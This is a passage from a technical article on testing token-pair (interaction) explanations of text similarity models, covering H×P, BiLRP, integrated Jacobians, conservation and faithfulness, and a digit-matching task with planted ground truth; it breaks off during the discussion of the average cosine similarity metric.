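# Testing token-interaction explanations with planted ground truth and input perturbation

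## Interaction explanations of text similarity and what makes one faithful

A text similarity model takes two pieces of text and returns one number for how close they are in meaning. Search engines use such models to match queries with documents, and AI systems that look up sources before answering use them to choose what to read. An interaction explanation is an attempt to explain that number with a table. The table has a row for each word of the first text and a column for each word of the second, and each cell holds a score for how much that pair of words contributed to the number. Researchers have devised several methods for filling in the table, and different methods can give different scores for the same two sentences. Choosing between them requires a way to check a table against the model it describes.

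### From two texts to one number

The model first splits each text into tokens, which are words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. Each token starts with a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred. The layers of a neural network then update the vectors in sequence, mixing into each one some information from the tokens around it. By the last layer, "bank" in a sentence about rivers has a different vector from "bank" in a sentence about loans.

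At this point a ten-token text has ten vectors and a thirty-token text has thirty. Pooling reduces each set to a single vector for the whole text, called its embedding. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) lists the common methods: averaging all the token vectors, taking the vector of a special summary token, or, less often, keeping the largest value in each dimension. Retrieval models built on large language models often use the last token's vector instead, according to *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026).

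The same network usually encodes each text separately, an arrangement called a Siamese encoder. The model combines the two embeddings only at the end, with a dot product, which multiplies them position by position and adds up the results. Many models instead use the cosine, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors so that only their directions count.

*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) adapted BERT, a widely used language model, to this design to make comparisons faster. BERT had previously compared two sentences by processing them together, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million runs of the network, or some 65 hours. With one embedding per sentence, the same job takes 10,000 runs and about five seconds. Processing the texts separately also affects the form an explanation must take, because tokens from one text don't interact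 with tokens from the other until the final multiplication.

### Why the score splits over pairs

The easiest case to see through is a model with no deep network in it, and Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start from there. Let x be a list with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, counting how often that word occurs in the first text, and let x′ be the same list for the second text. Let W be a table of word vectors, with W_i the vector for word i. The embedding of a text is then Wx, which is nothing more than the sum of the vectors of its words. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, formed sentence vectors in just this way when they were looking for promising sentence pairs for a public similarity contest. The score is the dot product of two such sums, and multiplying out the brackets gives

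$$y = \sum_{i,i'} \langle W_i, W_{i'} \rangle \, x_i x'_{i'}$$

where the angle brackets stand for a dot product. Every term involves one word from each text. If either word is absent, its count is zero and the term vanishes. No term belongs to a single word on its own.

This example compares "cheap flights" with "budget airfare", using made-up two-number vectors for the four words: cheap (1, 0), flights (0, 1), budget (5, 0) and airfare (1, 4). The first text has the embedding (1, 1) and the second has (6, 4), so the score is 6 + 4 = 10. The four pairwise dot products are as follows.

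| | budget | airfare | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| flights | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Column sum | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Half of the score comes from the pair cheap–budget, and most of the rest comes from flights–airfare. The cells add up exactly to the score, a property called conservation (or completeness). If the model used the cosine, every cell would be divided by the same number, about 10.2 here, and the pattern would not change.

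In a deep encoder with average pooling, one can still multiply out the brackets at the last layer to get an exact table of dot products between token vectors. But those vectors already contain a good deal of information from neighbouring tokens, and Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) caution in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that matching them is not the same as matching the input tokens. For example, a high value for two nouns may depend heavily on the adjectives in front of them. Tracing the similarity to the input tokens requires working backwards through the layers, which methods such as Hessian × Product and BiLRP do in different ways.

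*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) gives an example of the output hoped for from such a method. Two sentences about coffee have a similarity of 0.82, and the table, computed at the model's ninth layer, links "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other, and "coffee" to "coffee". Cells can also be negative. In another example, "poorly" reverses the meaning of a sentence, and its cells lower the score.

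### What one score per token leaves out

Most explanations of language models are first-order, meaning they give each token one score. Software usually displays these scores as a heatmap, with darker colours on the tokens that count for more. A pair table is a second-order explanation because it scores pairs of tokens. Summing the rows and columns of the table above gives the scores needed for heatmaps, which are 6 for "cheap", 4 for "flights" and 5 each for "budget" and "airfare".

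A second model could have the vectors of "budget" and "airfare" swapped. The embedding of "budget airfare" would still be (6, 4), the score would still be 10, and the heatmaps would be identical. But the largest cell in the table would now be cheap–airfare, at 5, followed by flights–budget, at 4, while cheap–budget would drop to 1 and flights–airfare to 0. The first model pairs the words sensibly and the second pairs them crosswise, but nobody could tell which is which from the heatmaps. The heatmaps can be computed from the table, but they don't contain enough information to recover it.

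The same loss occurs with real models. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, studied models that score how well a caption fits a picture. With a pair table, they can select a phrase in the caption and see which region of the picture it goes with. A first-order heatmap spreads the overall score over the picture or the caption, but omits the link between them. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives an example from fact-checking. Highlighting "Rodney", "California" and "USA" as important tokens does not show that the "Rodney" in the claim corresponds to the "Rodney" in the evidence, although this correspondence helps support the verdict.

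Some explanations score both individual tokens and pairs of tokens. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) describe a similarity with a constant, a term for each token and a term for each pair, including pairs within the same input. Including within-input pairs is reasonable for a deep encoder, which has to combine "not" and "good" before either is useful in a comparison. A table of only cross-text pairs has no separate entry for that combination and has to spread it over several cells. Pair tables are still an established method, and *Xetrieval* (2026) lists them among the current token-level explanations of embedding-based search.

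### Faithful, plausible, accurate

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible when it convinces people. "Reasoning process" is a loose term for a neural network. In practice it means either how the model computes its output on a given input or how it behaves when the input changes. An explanation can be accurate about one without being accurate about the other, which causes much of the difficulty discussed later.

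A faithful explanation can be unconvincing when the model is inaccurate. Cer and colleagues use "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" to illustrate a similarity of 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. Suppose a model wrongly rates them as nearly identical because it responds to "flew" and "nest" and hardly at all to the direction of flight. A faithful table for it has large values at flew–flew and nest–nest and a value near zero at out–into. Most readers would find that table unconvincing because it ignores the one difference that matters, but it correctly describes the model. A table with a large negative value at out–into would look better but hide the flaw that someone inspecting the model would want to find.

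Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using human judgement, or human-written labels for the correct answer, to test faithfulness. An explanation method has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) likewise defines plausibility so that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct, and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

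Sun lists usefulness as a third quality, but an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlights that look sensible and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

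Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness to be judged by degree. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find some input on which it is wrong. A yes-or-no test would therefore label nearly every explanation unfaithful, which is not very informative. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the graded view and adds that an explanation must be able to fail the test. The paper cites earlier work on explanation methods whose output stays the same when random weights replace the model's own. Such a method cannot be explaining anything about the model, even if its pictures look good.

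### Several claims in one table

A score in a table of token pairs can be read in three ways. A 5 in the cheap–budget cell could mean that the pair contributes five of the ten points of similarity. It could mean only that this pair ranks as more important than the others. It could also be a prediction of how the similarity score will change if the pair is removed. Each reading is a different claim about the model, and each can be true where the others are false.

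Möller and colleagues conclude that their table faithfully explains which aspects of the inputs the model treats as important, because its cells provably add up to the model's output, apart from a numerical error that they can measure. This is a weak constraint. A table with 2.5 in all four cells also adds up to 10, yet it contains no information about the words. Any advantage their table has over that one must come from how the method computes the individual cells. They also acknowledge that the scores can show which pairs are relevant to a prediction but not why.

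A ranking may correctly identify the largest token pairs and still be a poor summary of where the score came from. Someone who wants the ranking will mostly look at the top few pairs, and the share of the score they account for varies widely. Over 1,000 sentence pairs, Möller and colleagues found that the top 5% of token pairs, ordered by absolute size, added up on average to 77% of the model's score, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. For some sentence pairs, the top token pairs add up to far more than the score or even have the wrong sign, and the smaller ones make up the difference. To get the standard deviation below 5%, they had to include at least 78% of all token pairs.

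The removal reading matters most in practice, because it concerns what the model will do. It holds in the small example, where removing "cheap" lowers the score from 10 to 4, and this drop of 6 equals the row sum. The drops for all four words are 6, 4, 5 and 5. They add up to 20, twice the score, because each cell disappears when either of its words is removed and is therefore counted twice. Isolating one pair takes four scores: the full one (10), the one without "cheap" (4), the one without "budget" (5) and the one without both (4). Then 10 − 4 − 5 + 4 = 5, the value in the cell.

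This no longer holds when the score is the cosine. "Budget" and "airfare" have equal column sums, so they have equal shares of the score. The cosine of the two texts is 0.98. Removing "budget" lowers it to 0.86, while removing "airfare" lowers it to 0.71, a drop more than twice as large. The table is correct, but removing a word changes the length and direction of the embedding as well as deleting some cells, and the shares do not reflect that change.

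Inside a deep network the gap can be wider. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how, using the product of three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A common rule divides the credit equally at every multiplication. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the shares are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they are 12, 6 and 6. Both sets add up to 24, so conservation gives no reason to prefer either. Setting any one input to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0, so neither set correctly predicts the effect of removing any of the three inputs.

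*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on first-order methods. Suppose a method's scores always add up to the output, measured against some reference, and also satisfy linearity, another common condition. For reasonably rich models, a user who infers from these scores how the output responds to a change in one feature may do no better than guessing. The model may still use a feature that scores zero, and increasing a feature with a positive score may not raise the output. The theorems cover single features rather than pairs, but Opitz and colleagues cite them as a limit on similarity explanations too, and the 2 × 3 × 4 case suggests that pair tables have a similar limit.

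One response is to define faithfulness as accurate prediction. Baniecki and colleagues mask tokens at random, add up the explanation's terms for the tokens that remain, and compare the total with the similarity the model gives to the masked inputs. The smaller the average squared difference, the more faithful the explanation. This test is precise, and an explanation can fail it. But it measures only one of the readings of "faithful", so a table designed to divide up a score could do badly on the test even if its division is correct.

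### Checking without an answer key

In the text similarity contest run by Cer and colleagues, five crowd workers rated most of the sentence pairs from 0 to 5, and the organisers averaged the ratings to get one reference score per pair. We can use the reference score to check whether a model's score is about right, but not to find out which words led to the model's score.

Lopez-Gazpio, Maritxalar and colleagues (2016) go further in *Why do you say they are similar?*. They had annotators cut sentences into short segments, match the segments across the two sentences and rate each match. In the headlines "12 killed in bus accident in Pakistan" and "10 killed in road accident in NW Pakistan", the annotators matched "12" with "10" and rated the match 4 out of 5. Annotating 1,501 sentence pairs took 70 hours, which may be one reason such datasets are rare. A bigger problem is that the matches record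 how people compare the headlines. A model might get nothing from the two numbers and nearly everything from "killed" and "Pakistan". A faithful table for that model would disagree with the annotators, so scoring explanations against such data measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) used two kinds of check to address this lack of detailed ground truth. Most tests in the area resemble one or the other.

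One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to plant the ground truth. The experimenter chooses a similarity rule that makes the relevant pairs obvious, trains a network to follow it, and compares the network's explanation with those pairs. Eberle and colleagues wrote such a rule by hand and trained a network to reproduce its scores, while Vasileiou and Eberle trained a language model to count the nouns that two sentences share. The task's design determines the correct pairs, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of what a good explanation looks like. But the test assumes that the network uses those pairs to solve the task, and two systems can compute the same outputs differently. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rely on several assumptions, including that equal predictions imply equal reasoning.

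The other check is to perturb the input and see how the model's output changes. If a table puts most of the relevance on a few tokens, deleting those tokens should change the embedding substantially, and a text made up of only those tokens should have an embedding close to the original. Experimenters can do this with ordinary sentences and any model they can run, without knowing in advance how the model works. But the altered texts are fragments, often unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to them may be a poor guide to how it handled the full sentence. Deleting tokens one at a time also leaves the individual pairs in the table largely untested. Deleting "cheap" removes its cells with "budget" and "airfare" together, so the test checks the row sums.

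## How the explanation methods assign a score to each token pair

Work on text similarity models often uses four methods: products of token embeddings, Hessian × Product (H×P), BiLRP and integrated Jacobians. All four use the model's internal values. Methods based on Shapley or Banzhaf values from game theory instead compare the model's outputs when different parts of the input are present.

The four also share a structure. The similarity is a dot product, so it is a sum over the positions, or dimensions, of the two embeddings. If φ_m(x) is the m-th number in the first text's embedding, φ_m(x′) is the m-th number in the second's, and each embedding has h numbers, then

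$$y = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$$

Each method divides every φ_m(x) among the tokens of the first text and every φ_m(x′) among the tokens of the second. Writing C_sm for the share of token s in the first text and C′_tm for the share of token t in the second, the score of the pair is

$$R_{st} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} C_{sm}\,C'_{tm}$$

If the shares in each dimension add up to the embedding's number for that dimension, the whole table adds up to y. A text's shares do not depend on the text it is compared with, so software can store them and, as Vasileiou and Eberle point out, reuse them when the same sentence comes up again. The methods therefore differ only in how they split a single embedding number among the tokens of a single text.

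### Products of token embeddings

With average pooling, a token's obvious share of each number in the embedding is the corresponding number in its last-layer vector divided by the token count. The pair scores then form the last-layer table described earlier. This method is a natural comparison because it needs only one run of the model per text and no derivatives, and Vasileiou and Eberle use it that way. It fits other kinds of pooling less well. If the embedding is the vector of a special summary token, the last-layer vectors of the ordinary words don't enter the final multiplication, so a table of their products is not a breakdown of the score.

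Some search models don't use pooling. ColBERT, which Opitz and colleagues describe, finds the highest dot product between each query token and any document token, then adds up these maxima to get the score. The table of dot products is therefore part of the model's own computation, but it is still computed from last-layer vectors, which include context from other tokens.

This context can hide a word's contribution. In an example from Möller and colleagues, "poorly" reverses the meaning of a sentence, and its negative contribution appears when they trace the score back to layer eleven or layer seven of the encoder, but not at the output layer. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, 95% of the cells at the output layer were positive, while 38% of the cells at layer eleven were negative. Presumably the vectors of neighbouring words already include the effect of "poorly" by the output layer.

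### Hessian × Product

H×P divides the embedding numbers by means of derivatives, and it goes all the way back to the input. The input here is a long list containing every number in the text's starting token vectors, x_i for the first text and x′_i′ for the second. The formula is

$$R_{ii'} = x_i\, x'_{i'}\, \big[\nabla^2 y(x,x')\big]_{ii'}$$

The last factor is an entry in the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. It measures how much the effect of x_i on the similarity changes as x′_i′ changes. A token pair's score is the sum of the scores of all the numbers that belong to the pair, so the total does not change.

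Eberle and colleagues derive the formula from a Taylor expansion, which reconstructs a function's value at one point from its value and derivatives at another. They expand from a point near zero, where both inputs are scaled down to a tiny fraction of their original values. The embeddings there are practically zero, so the constant term vanishes. Each term for a single input also vanishes because it contains the other text's embedding as a factor, leaving only the terms for pairs.

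Those terms contain the derivatives near zero, but the formula uses the derivatives at the actual input. Replacing the former with the latter is valid if the encoder is positively homogeneous, meaning that φ(tx) = tφ(x) for every t > 0, because the derivatives are then the same all along the line from zero to x. Networks made of weighted sums and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, meet this condition if they have no biases (constants that a layer adds whatever the input). Eberle and colleagues prove that H×P is conservative for such networks. They also note that Integrated Hessians, a more general method for pairs of features, reduces to H×P in this case.

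H×P calculates each input number's share by multiplying its value by its gradient, the slope of the embedding number with respect to that input. This is Gradient × Input, an old method for explaining classifiers. H×P, which multiplies two such gradients together, has the same main weakness. A gradient describes the response to a tiny change at one point. In deep networks it can differ greatly between neighbouring points, and each added layer makes it larger, more variable and less informative.

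### BiLRP

BiLRP is the answer of Eberle and colleagues to this noise. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from a network's output and passes it back one layer at a time, each layer dividing what it receives among the units below. BiLRP passes back relevance for pairs of units, one from each copy of the encoder:

$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k,k'} \frac{a_j a_{j'}\,\rho(w_{jk})\,\rho(w_{j'k'})}{\sum_{l,l'} a_l a_{l'}\,\rho(w_{lk})\,\rho(w_{l'k'})}\,R_{kk'}, \qquad \rho(w) = w + \gamma w^{+}$$

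Here a_j is the activation of unit j in the lower layer, w_jk is the weight from j to unit k in the layer above, and w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The fraction is the share that the pair (j, j′) contributed to the pair (k, k′). These fractions add up to one, so the total score stays the same from each layer to the one below, again provided there are no biases.

The parameter γ enlarges the positive weights before the division, which makes the negative ones count for less. A small example shows the effect. An encoder has a single output, 3x₁ − x₂, with negative results set to zero, and both texts have the input (1, 1). Each embedding is 2 and the score is 4. Under H×P the shares of the two inputs are 3 and −1. With γ = 1, the weights used for the division become 6 and −1, so the shares are 2.4 and −0.4. The two tables are

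$$\text{H×P: } \begin{pmatrix} 9 & -3 \\ -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{BiLRP, } \gamma = 1\text{: } \begin{pmatrix} 5.76 & -0.96 \\ -0.96 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both add up to 4. As γ grows further, the top left cell approaches 4 and the others approach zero, so the second input drops out of the explanation even though it lowers each embedding from 3 to 2. In this tiny network, H×P describes the computation more literally, and damping the negative cells only loses information. Damping helps if the large contributions that cancel each other in a deep network are mostly noise, which has to be tested empirically. Conservation holds for every γ, so it cannot be used to decide whether damping helps. Eberle and colleagues used a task with planted ground truth to see which values of γ work best.

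Applied literally, the rule needs a score for every pair of units in every layer. For two texts of 20 tokens with 768 numbers per token, that is about 236 million scores per layer. Eberle and colleagues show that the same result comes from running ordinary LRP separately on each embedding dimension and combining the results at the end:

$$\text{BiLRP}(y,x,x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x) \otimes \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x')$$

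The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the other. This is the structure of shares and products described above, and it reduces the 236 million to about 24 million. The method needs one backward pass through the network for each dimension of each text's embedding, or 2h in all. Vasileiou and Eberle report that this takes around two minutes for embeddings of 768 numbers on a graphics processor with 12 gigabytes of memory. For an image network with far more outputs, Eberle and colleagues added a random projection to 100 dimensions to save time.

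Eberle and colleagues prove that BiLRP with γ = 0 gives the same table as H×P for ReLU networks and for common pooling layers. In these cases, any difference between the two methods comes from γ.

### The rules for Transformers

Most current text encoders are Transformers, and Transformers are not positively homogeneous. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out where Gradient × Input goes wrong in them. One culprit is layer normalization, a step that rescales values to a standard spread. Doubling everything that goes in leaves what comes out almost unchanged, and since Gradient × Input adds up to the response to exactly that kind of scaling, it adds up to almost nothing. The fraction of relevance that gets through is

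$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}$$

where Var[x] is the variance of the incoming values and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 survives.

The other cause is attention. An attention head replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of the tokens around it, and the weights depend on those same vectors. A token therefore affects the result through both the content it supplies and its influence on the weights. Ali and colleagues show that this adds a usually nonzero term to the sum of the scores, so some attention heads get too much relevance and others too little.

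To fix this, they treat the attention weights and the scaling factor in layer normalization as fixed numbers when computing the explanation. Both steps then become linear, and relevance passes through them without loss. The model's predictions stay the same because only the backward pass changes. Vasileiou and Eberle use both rules in BiLRP and add a third for GeLU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU that many Transformers use. This rule passes relevance through GeLU in proportion to the activations. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for Transformers left this activation step out and applied special rules only inside the attention blocks. Vasileiou and Eberle use the GeLU rule for their BERT-type models but not for SGPT, a GPT-type model.

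They set γ to zero in all other layers. The name BiLRP therefore covers two different corrections to H×P, and evidence that one works is not evidence for the other. In the ReLU networks of Eberle and colleagues, BiLRP damps negative contributions. In Transformers it does no damping and amounts to H×P on a copy of the network with some input-dependent terms held constant.

A drawback of freezing attention is that a token gets credit for the content it passes on but none for its effect on the attention weights. If "not" affected a model mainly by changing which words attend to which, its cells could have small values even though the model's score depended heavily on it.

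### Integrated Jacobians

Möller and colleagues deal with unreliable gradients by averaging them. They choose a reference input r, which stands for a text without content, and draw a straight line from it to the actual input. They then compute the derivatives of the embedding at many points on the line and take the mean. For inputs a and b with references r_a and r_b, the score of a pair of input numbers is

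$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i\,\big(J_a^{\top} J_b\big)_{ij}\,(b - r_b)_j, \qquad (J_a)_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial e_k\big(r_a + \alpha(a - r_a)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where e_k is the k-th number in the embedding. A Jacobian is a table of the derivatives of several outputs with respect to several inputs, and J_a is its average along the line. If the encoder is positively homogeneous and the reference is zero, the derivatives are the same at every point on the line. Averaging then changes nothing, and the result is once more the H×P table. It is on Transformers that the methods part ways, with BiLRP freezing the troublesome steps and integrated Jacobians averaging over them.

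What the table adds up to follows from calculus. Writing f for the similarity, the sum of all cells is

$$f(a,b) - f(a,r_b) - f(r_a,b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

This is the same four-way difference that isolated the cheap–budget cell earlier, applied to whole texts instead of single words. It equals the score f(a,b) only if the other three terms are zero, so the reference must have zero similarity to everything, including itself.

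No ordinary input to a sentence encoder is likely to have that property. Möller and colleagues use a row of padding tokens, the filler that evens out the lengths of texts, and subtract its embedding from every embedding the model produces, which places the reference at exactly zero. The cosine is undefined for a zero vector, so they also replace it with the dot product. Both changes alter the scores, so they then have to fine-tune the model. On a standard similarity benchmark, the cosine scores of their best adapted model had a rank correlation of 85.9 (out of 100) with human ratings, against 87.6 for its unadapted counterpart. The adapted model's dot product, which is the score that the table adds up to, reached 82.6. The exact explanation applies only to the adapted model, so using it to explain the original requires assuming that the two work alike.

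Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024), in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, reduced this drop in performance. They argue that the model can keep the cosine because the numerical average never uses the reference point itself, and their new exact model came within 0.3 points of an unmodified model with the same training. They also tried the formula on unmodified models. In these models, the similarity between two padding sequences is close to one rather than zero, so the table adds up to roughly the score plus one. For a sentence pair with a similarity of 0.3, more than three quarters of the total would be unrelated to the sentences' similarity, and there is no way to tell which cells contain the surplus.

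The approximate tables agreed fairly well with the exact ones near the output and less well in earlier layers. Among sentence pairs with a similarity above 0.5, the average rank correlation between the two tables was 0.60 at layer ten and 0.40 at layer nine. The largest cells agreed better than these correlations suggest. Even at layer eight, the overlap between the ten largest cells in each table was 0.60. But the exact and approximate tables come from two separately trained models, so part of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the models.

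Depth also affects how much computation is needed. Each point on the line needs its own set of backward passes. In the 2023 experiments, 50 points reduced the gap between table and score to about 0.005 at layer nine. Layer seven needed 1,000 points, and in layers below seven the error had not begun to converge after 2,500, although a different encoder of the same depth did much better. Published tables therefore often stop at a middle layer, where a row labelled "coffee" already represents "coffee" in its context.

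Moeller and colleagues extended the derivation to pairs of different encoders, such as one for captions and one for pictures. They used a black image as the reference for the picture encoder. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies the method to such models to find which parts of a sentence match which parts of a picture.

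### Conservation as a check

Vasileiou and Eberle tested conservation for 300 sentence pairs on a Sentence-BERT (SBERT) model by comparing the relevance that reached the input with the sum of the embedding's numbers. This tests the shares within a text rather than the finished pair table, but a table built from shares that don't add up is unlikely to add up either. For H×P, the two quantities were unrelated. For BiLRP, they were linearly related but not equal, and they attributed the remaining gap to biases, whose contribution belongs to no token.

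This is a serious weakness of H×P on Transformers, because a cell cannot be a share of the output if the total is unrelated to the output. The cells could still be useful for ranking. Ali and colleagues found that Gradient × Input totals were almost anticorrelated with the output of a Transformer that recognises handwritten digits from image patches. They also put the patches back in order of relevance and measured how quickly the correct prediction returned, with 1 as the best possible score. Gradient × Input scored 0.942 and the conservative version of LRP scored 0.948. The gap was wider on a set of film reviews, at 0.847 against 0.908. Rankings were better with conservation in both cases, but on the digits Gradient × Input still put the patches in nearly the right order despite its badly wrong totals.

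Passing the check that the shares add up is less informative than failing it. In BiLRP, the denominator of the propagation rule forces the shares to add up, so a correct total mainly confirms that the rules suit the architecture and that the code is right. Both tables for the encoder 3x₁ − x₂ pass, and so does the table for any other value of γ.

### What an exact total leaves open

The table for a ten-token text and a twelve-token text has 120 cells, and conservation is a single equation. It leaves 119 of them free. The smallest interesting case has two tokens on each side and a score of 2:

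$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

If both texts consist of the words "tea" and "milk", the diagonal table matches each word with itself, the anti-diagonal table matches "tea" with "milk", and the uniform table gives every pair the same score. All three tables add up to 2 and have the same row and column sums.

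Möller and colleagues nevertheless call their tables "provably correct" because the cells add up to the prediction, and the 2024 paper repeats the argument. The same argument applies to all three tables, which contradict each other, so it can't show that any one of them is correct.

Real tables have this kind of slack too. In the 2024 experiments, the positive cells of an exact table sometimes added up to more than 1, the highest possible similarity, so negative cells had to offset the excess. Möller and colleagues conclude that negative cells are not entirely reliable even in exact tables. They also compared 87 sentences containing "not" with the same sentences without it, and in the exact model the contribution of "not" was negative only about 9% of the time. Opitz and colleagues cite several independent studies in which similarity models largely ignored negation, so the tables may well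 be accurate here. But the total would be just as exact if the method had put the effect of "not" in the wrong cells.

A defender can reply that the total is only a by-product. Each cell comes from a path integral and depends on how the embeddings respond to a particular input along the path, so an input that has no effect anywhere on the path gets zero. In the simple model from the start, where an embedding is a sum of word vectors, integrated Jacobians with a reference of zero give exactly the table of dot products. If the vectors of "tea" and "milk" have length one and are at right angles, this is the diagonal table, which rules out the other two.

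The method does much more than make the scores add up to the right total, but the integral still depends on the path whenever the encoder combines its inputs nonlinearly. Suppose that x₁ is 1 if a text contains "tea" and 0 otherwise, and that x₂ indicates "milk" in the same way. The encoder outputs x₁x₂, which is 1 only if both words are present, and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which is 1 if at least one is. Two texts that contain both words each have the embedding (1, 1), so their score is 2. An empty text has the embedding (0, 0), so it is a valid reference without any adjustment.

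Along the straight line, both words fade in together and each output splits evenly between them, which gives the uniform table. Another path brings in "milk" first and "tea" second, so the "at least one" output rises with "milk" and the "both" output rises with "tea". Using this path for both texts gives the diagonal table, and using it for one text and the opposite order for the other gives the anti-diagonal table. All three tables are exact path integrals for the same model, texts and reference.

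One argument for the straight line is that it favours neither word, and the uniform table is a sensible answer for an encoder this symmetrical. That argument rests on fairness between inputs, not on the exact total. In a language model, the line also passes through blends of padding and word vectors that no text would produce, so the table partly reflects how the encoder behaves on inputs it never receives.

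The shares also depend on the reference. For example, if an encoder adds its two inputs and a text has the values 3 and 1, the shares measured from (0, 0) are 3 and 1. Measured from (2, 0), with the embeddings shifted to match, they are 1 and 1, so the first input goes from three times as important as the second to equally important. Möller and colleagues call their reference arbitrary and choose padding tokens for simplicity. With the shift, the shares add up to the correct total for any other reference too.

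The same group has since become more cautious. Moeller and colleagues note that Bilodeau and colleagues have recently challenged the guarantee. Opitz and colleagues, including Möller, write that no method for explaining similarity is guaranteed to be faithful, and they recommend treating the methods as independent pieces of evidence. But H×P, BiLRP and integrated Jacobians are not fully independent, because all three produce the same table on a ReLU network without biases when γ and the reference are zero.

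## Digit matching: ground truth from a hard-coded rule

Conservation can't show which value of γ is best or whether BiLRP improves on H×P, so Eberle and colleagues compared the methods on a network trained to copy their hand-written rule.

### The rule and the network that copies it

The rule counts the matches between two random sequences of six digits. In 337105 and 397728, for example, both 3s in the first sequence match the 3 in the second, and the 7 in the first matches both 7s in the second. The score is 4, and the true table has a 1 in the cells for those four matches and a 0 in the other 32.

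The count ignores position. If the rule counted only matches in the same position, a network with an embedding of 50 numbers could not get its mean squared error on random digits below about 0.05, and the trained network reached 0.001. Counting matches across all positions takes only ten numbers, one for how often each digit occurs, because the dot product of two such lists is the number of matching pairs.

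The network receives each digit as a list of ten non-negative numbers, so a whole sequence is a list of 60. It has two hidden layers of 100 units each and a top layer of 50 units, whose output is the embedding. Eberle and colleagues gave different digits correlated lists, so the network has to learn to distinguish them. If the lists did not overlap, their dot products would already separate matches from non-matches.

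They trained it for 10,000 steps. An error of 0.001 means that the network's output is typically about 0.03 away from the true count, so rounding it would nearly always give the right answer. The million possible sequences form a trillion ordered pairs, far too many to memorise in 10,000 steps, so the network must have learnt something general about matching digits.

### Average cosine similarity and its floor

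Each explanation starts out with 60 × 60 = 3,600 cells. Adding up the 100 cells that belong to each pair of digits reduces it to a 6 × 6 table R, which can go side by side with the true table T. Eberle and colleagues measure the agreement with the cosine between the two, treating each table as one long list of numbers:

$$\cos(R,T) = \frac{\sum_{s,t} R_{st}\,T_{st}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t} R_{st}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t} T_{st}^2}}$$

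The average cosine similarity (ACS) is the mean of this value over many pairs of sequences. A value of 1 means the pattern is exactly right.

For a small example, suppose that both sequences are just 47. The true table and a possible explanation are

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the tables cell by cell and adding the products gives 4. The square roots in the denominator are 3 for R and 1.41 for T, so the cosine is 4 / 4.24 = 0.94. Without the stray −1, the cosine would be 1, and a stray +1 in its place would lower the cosine by the same amount.

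The cosine does not depend on overall scale. Multiplying every cell of R by 100 leaves it at 0.94, although the cells then sum to 300 instead of 3. ACS therefore tests only the pattern, and a method can score perfectly on it while badly violating conservation.

It also gives a good deal of credit for nothing. A table with the same positive number in every cell has no information about which digits match, but in the 2 × 2 example its cosine with the truth is 0.71. In general, if k of n pairs are true matches, a uniform table scores

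$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

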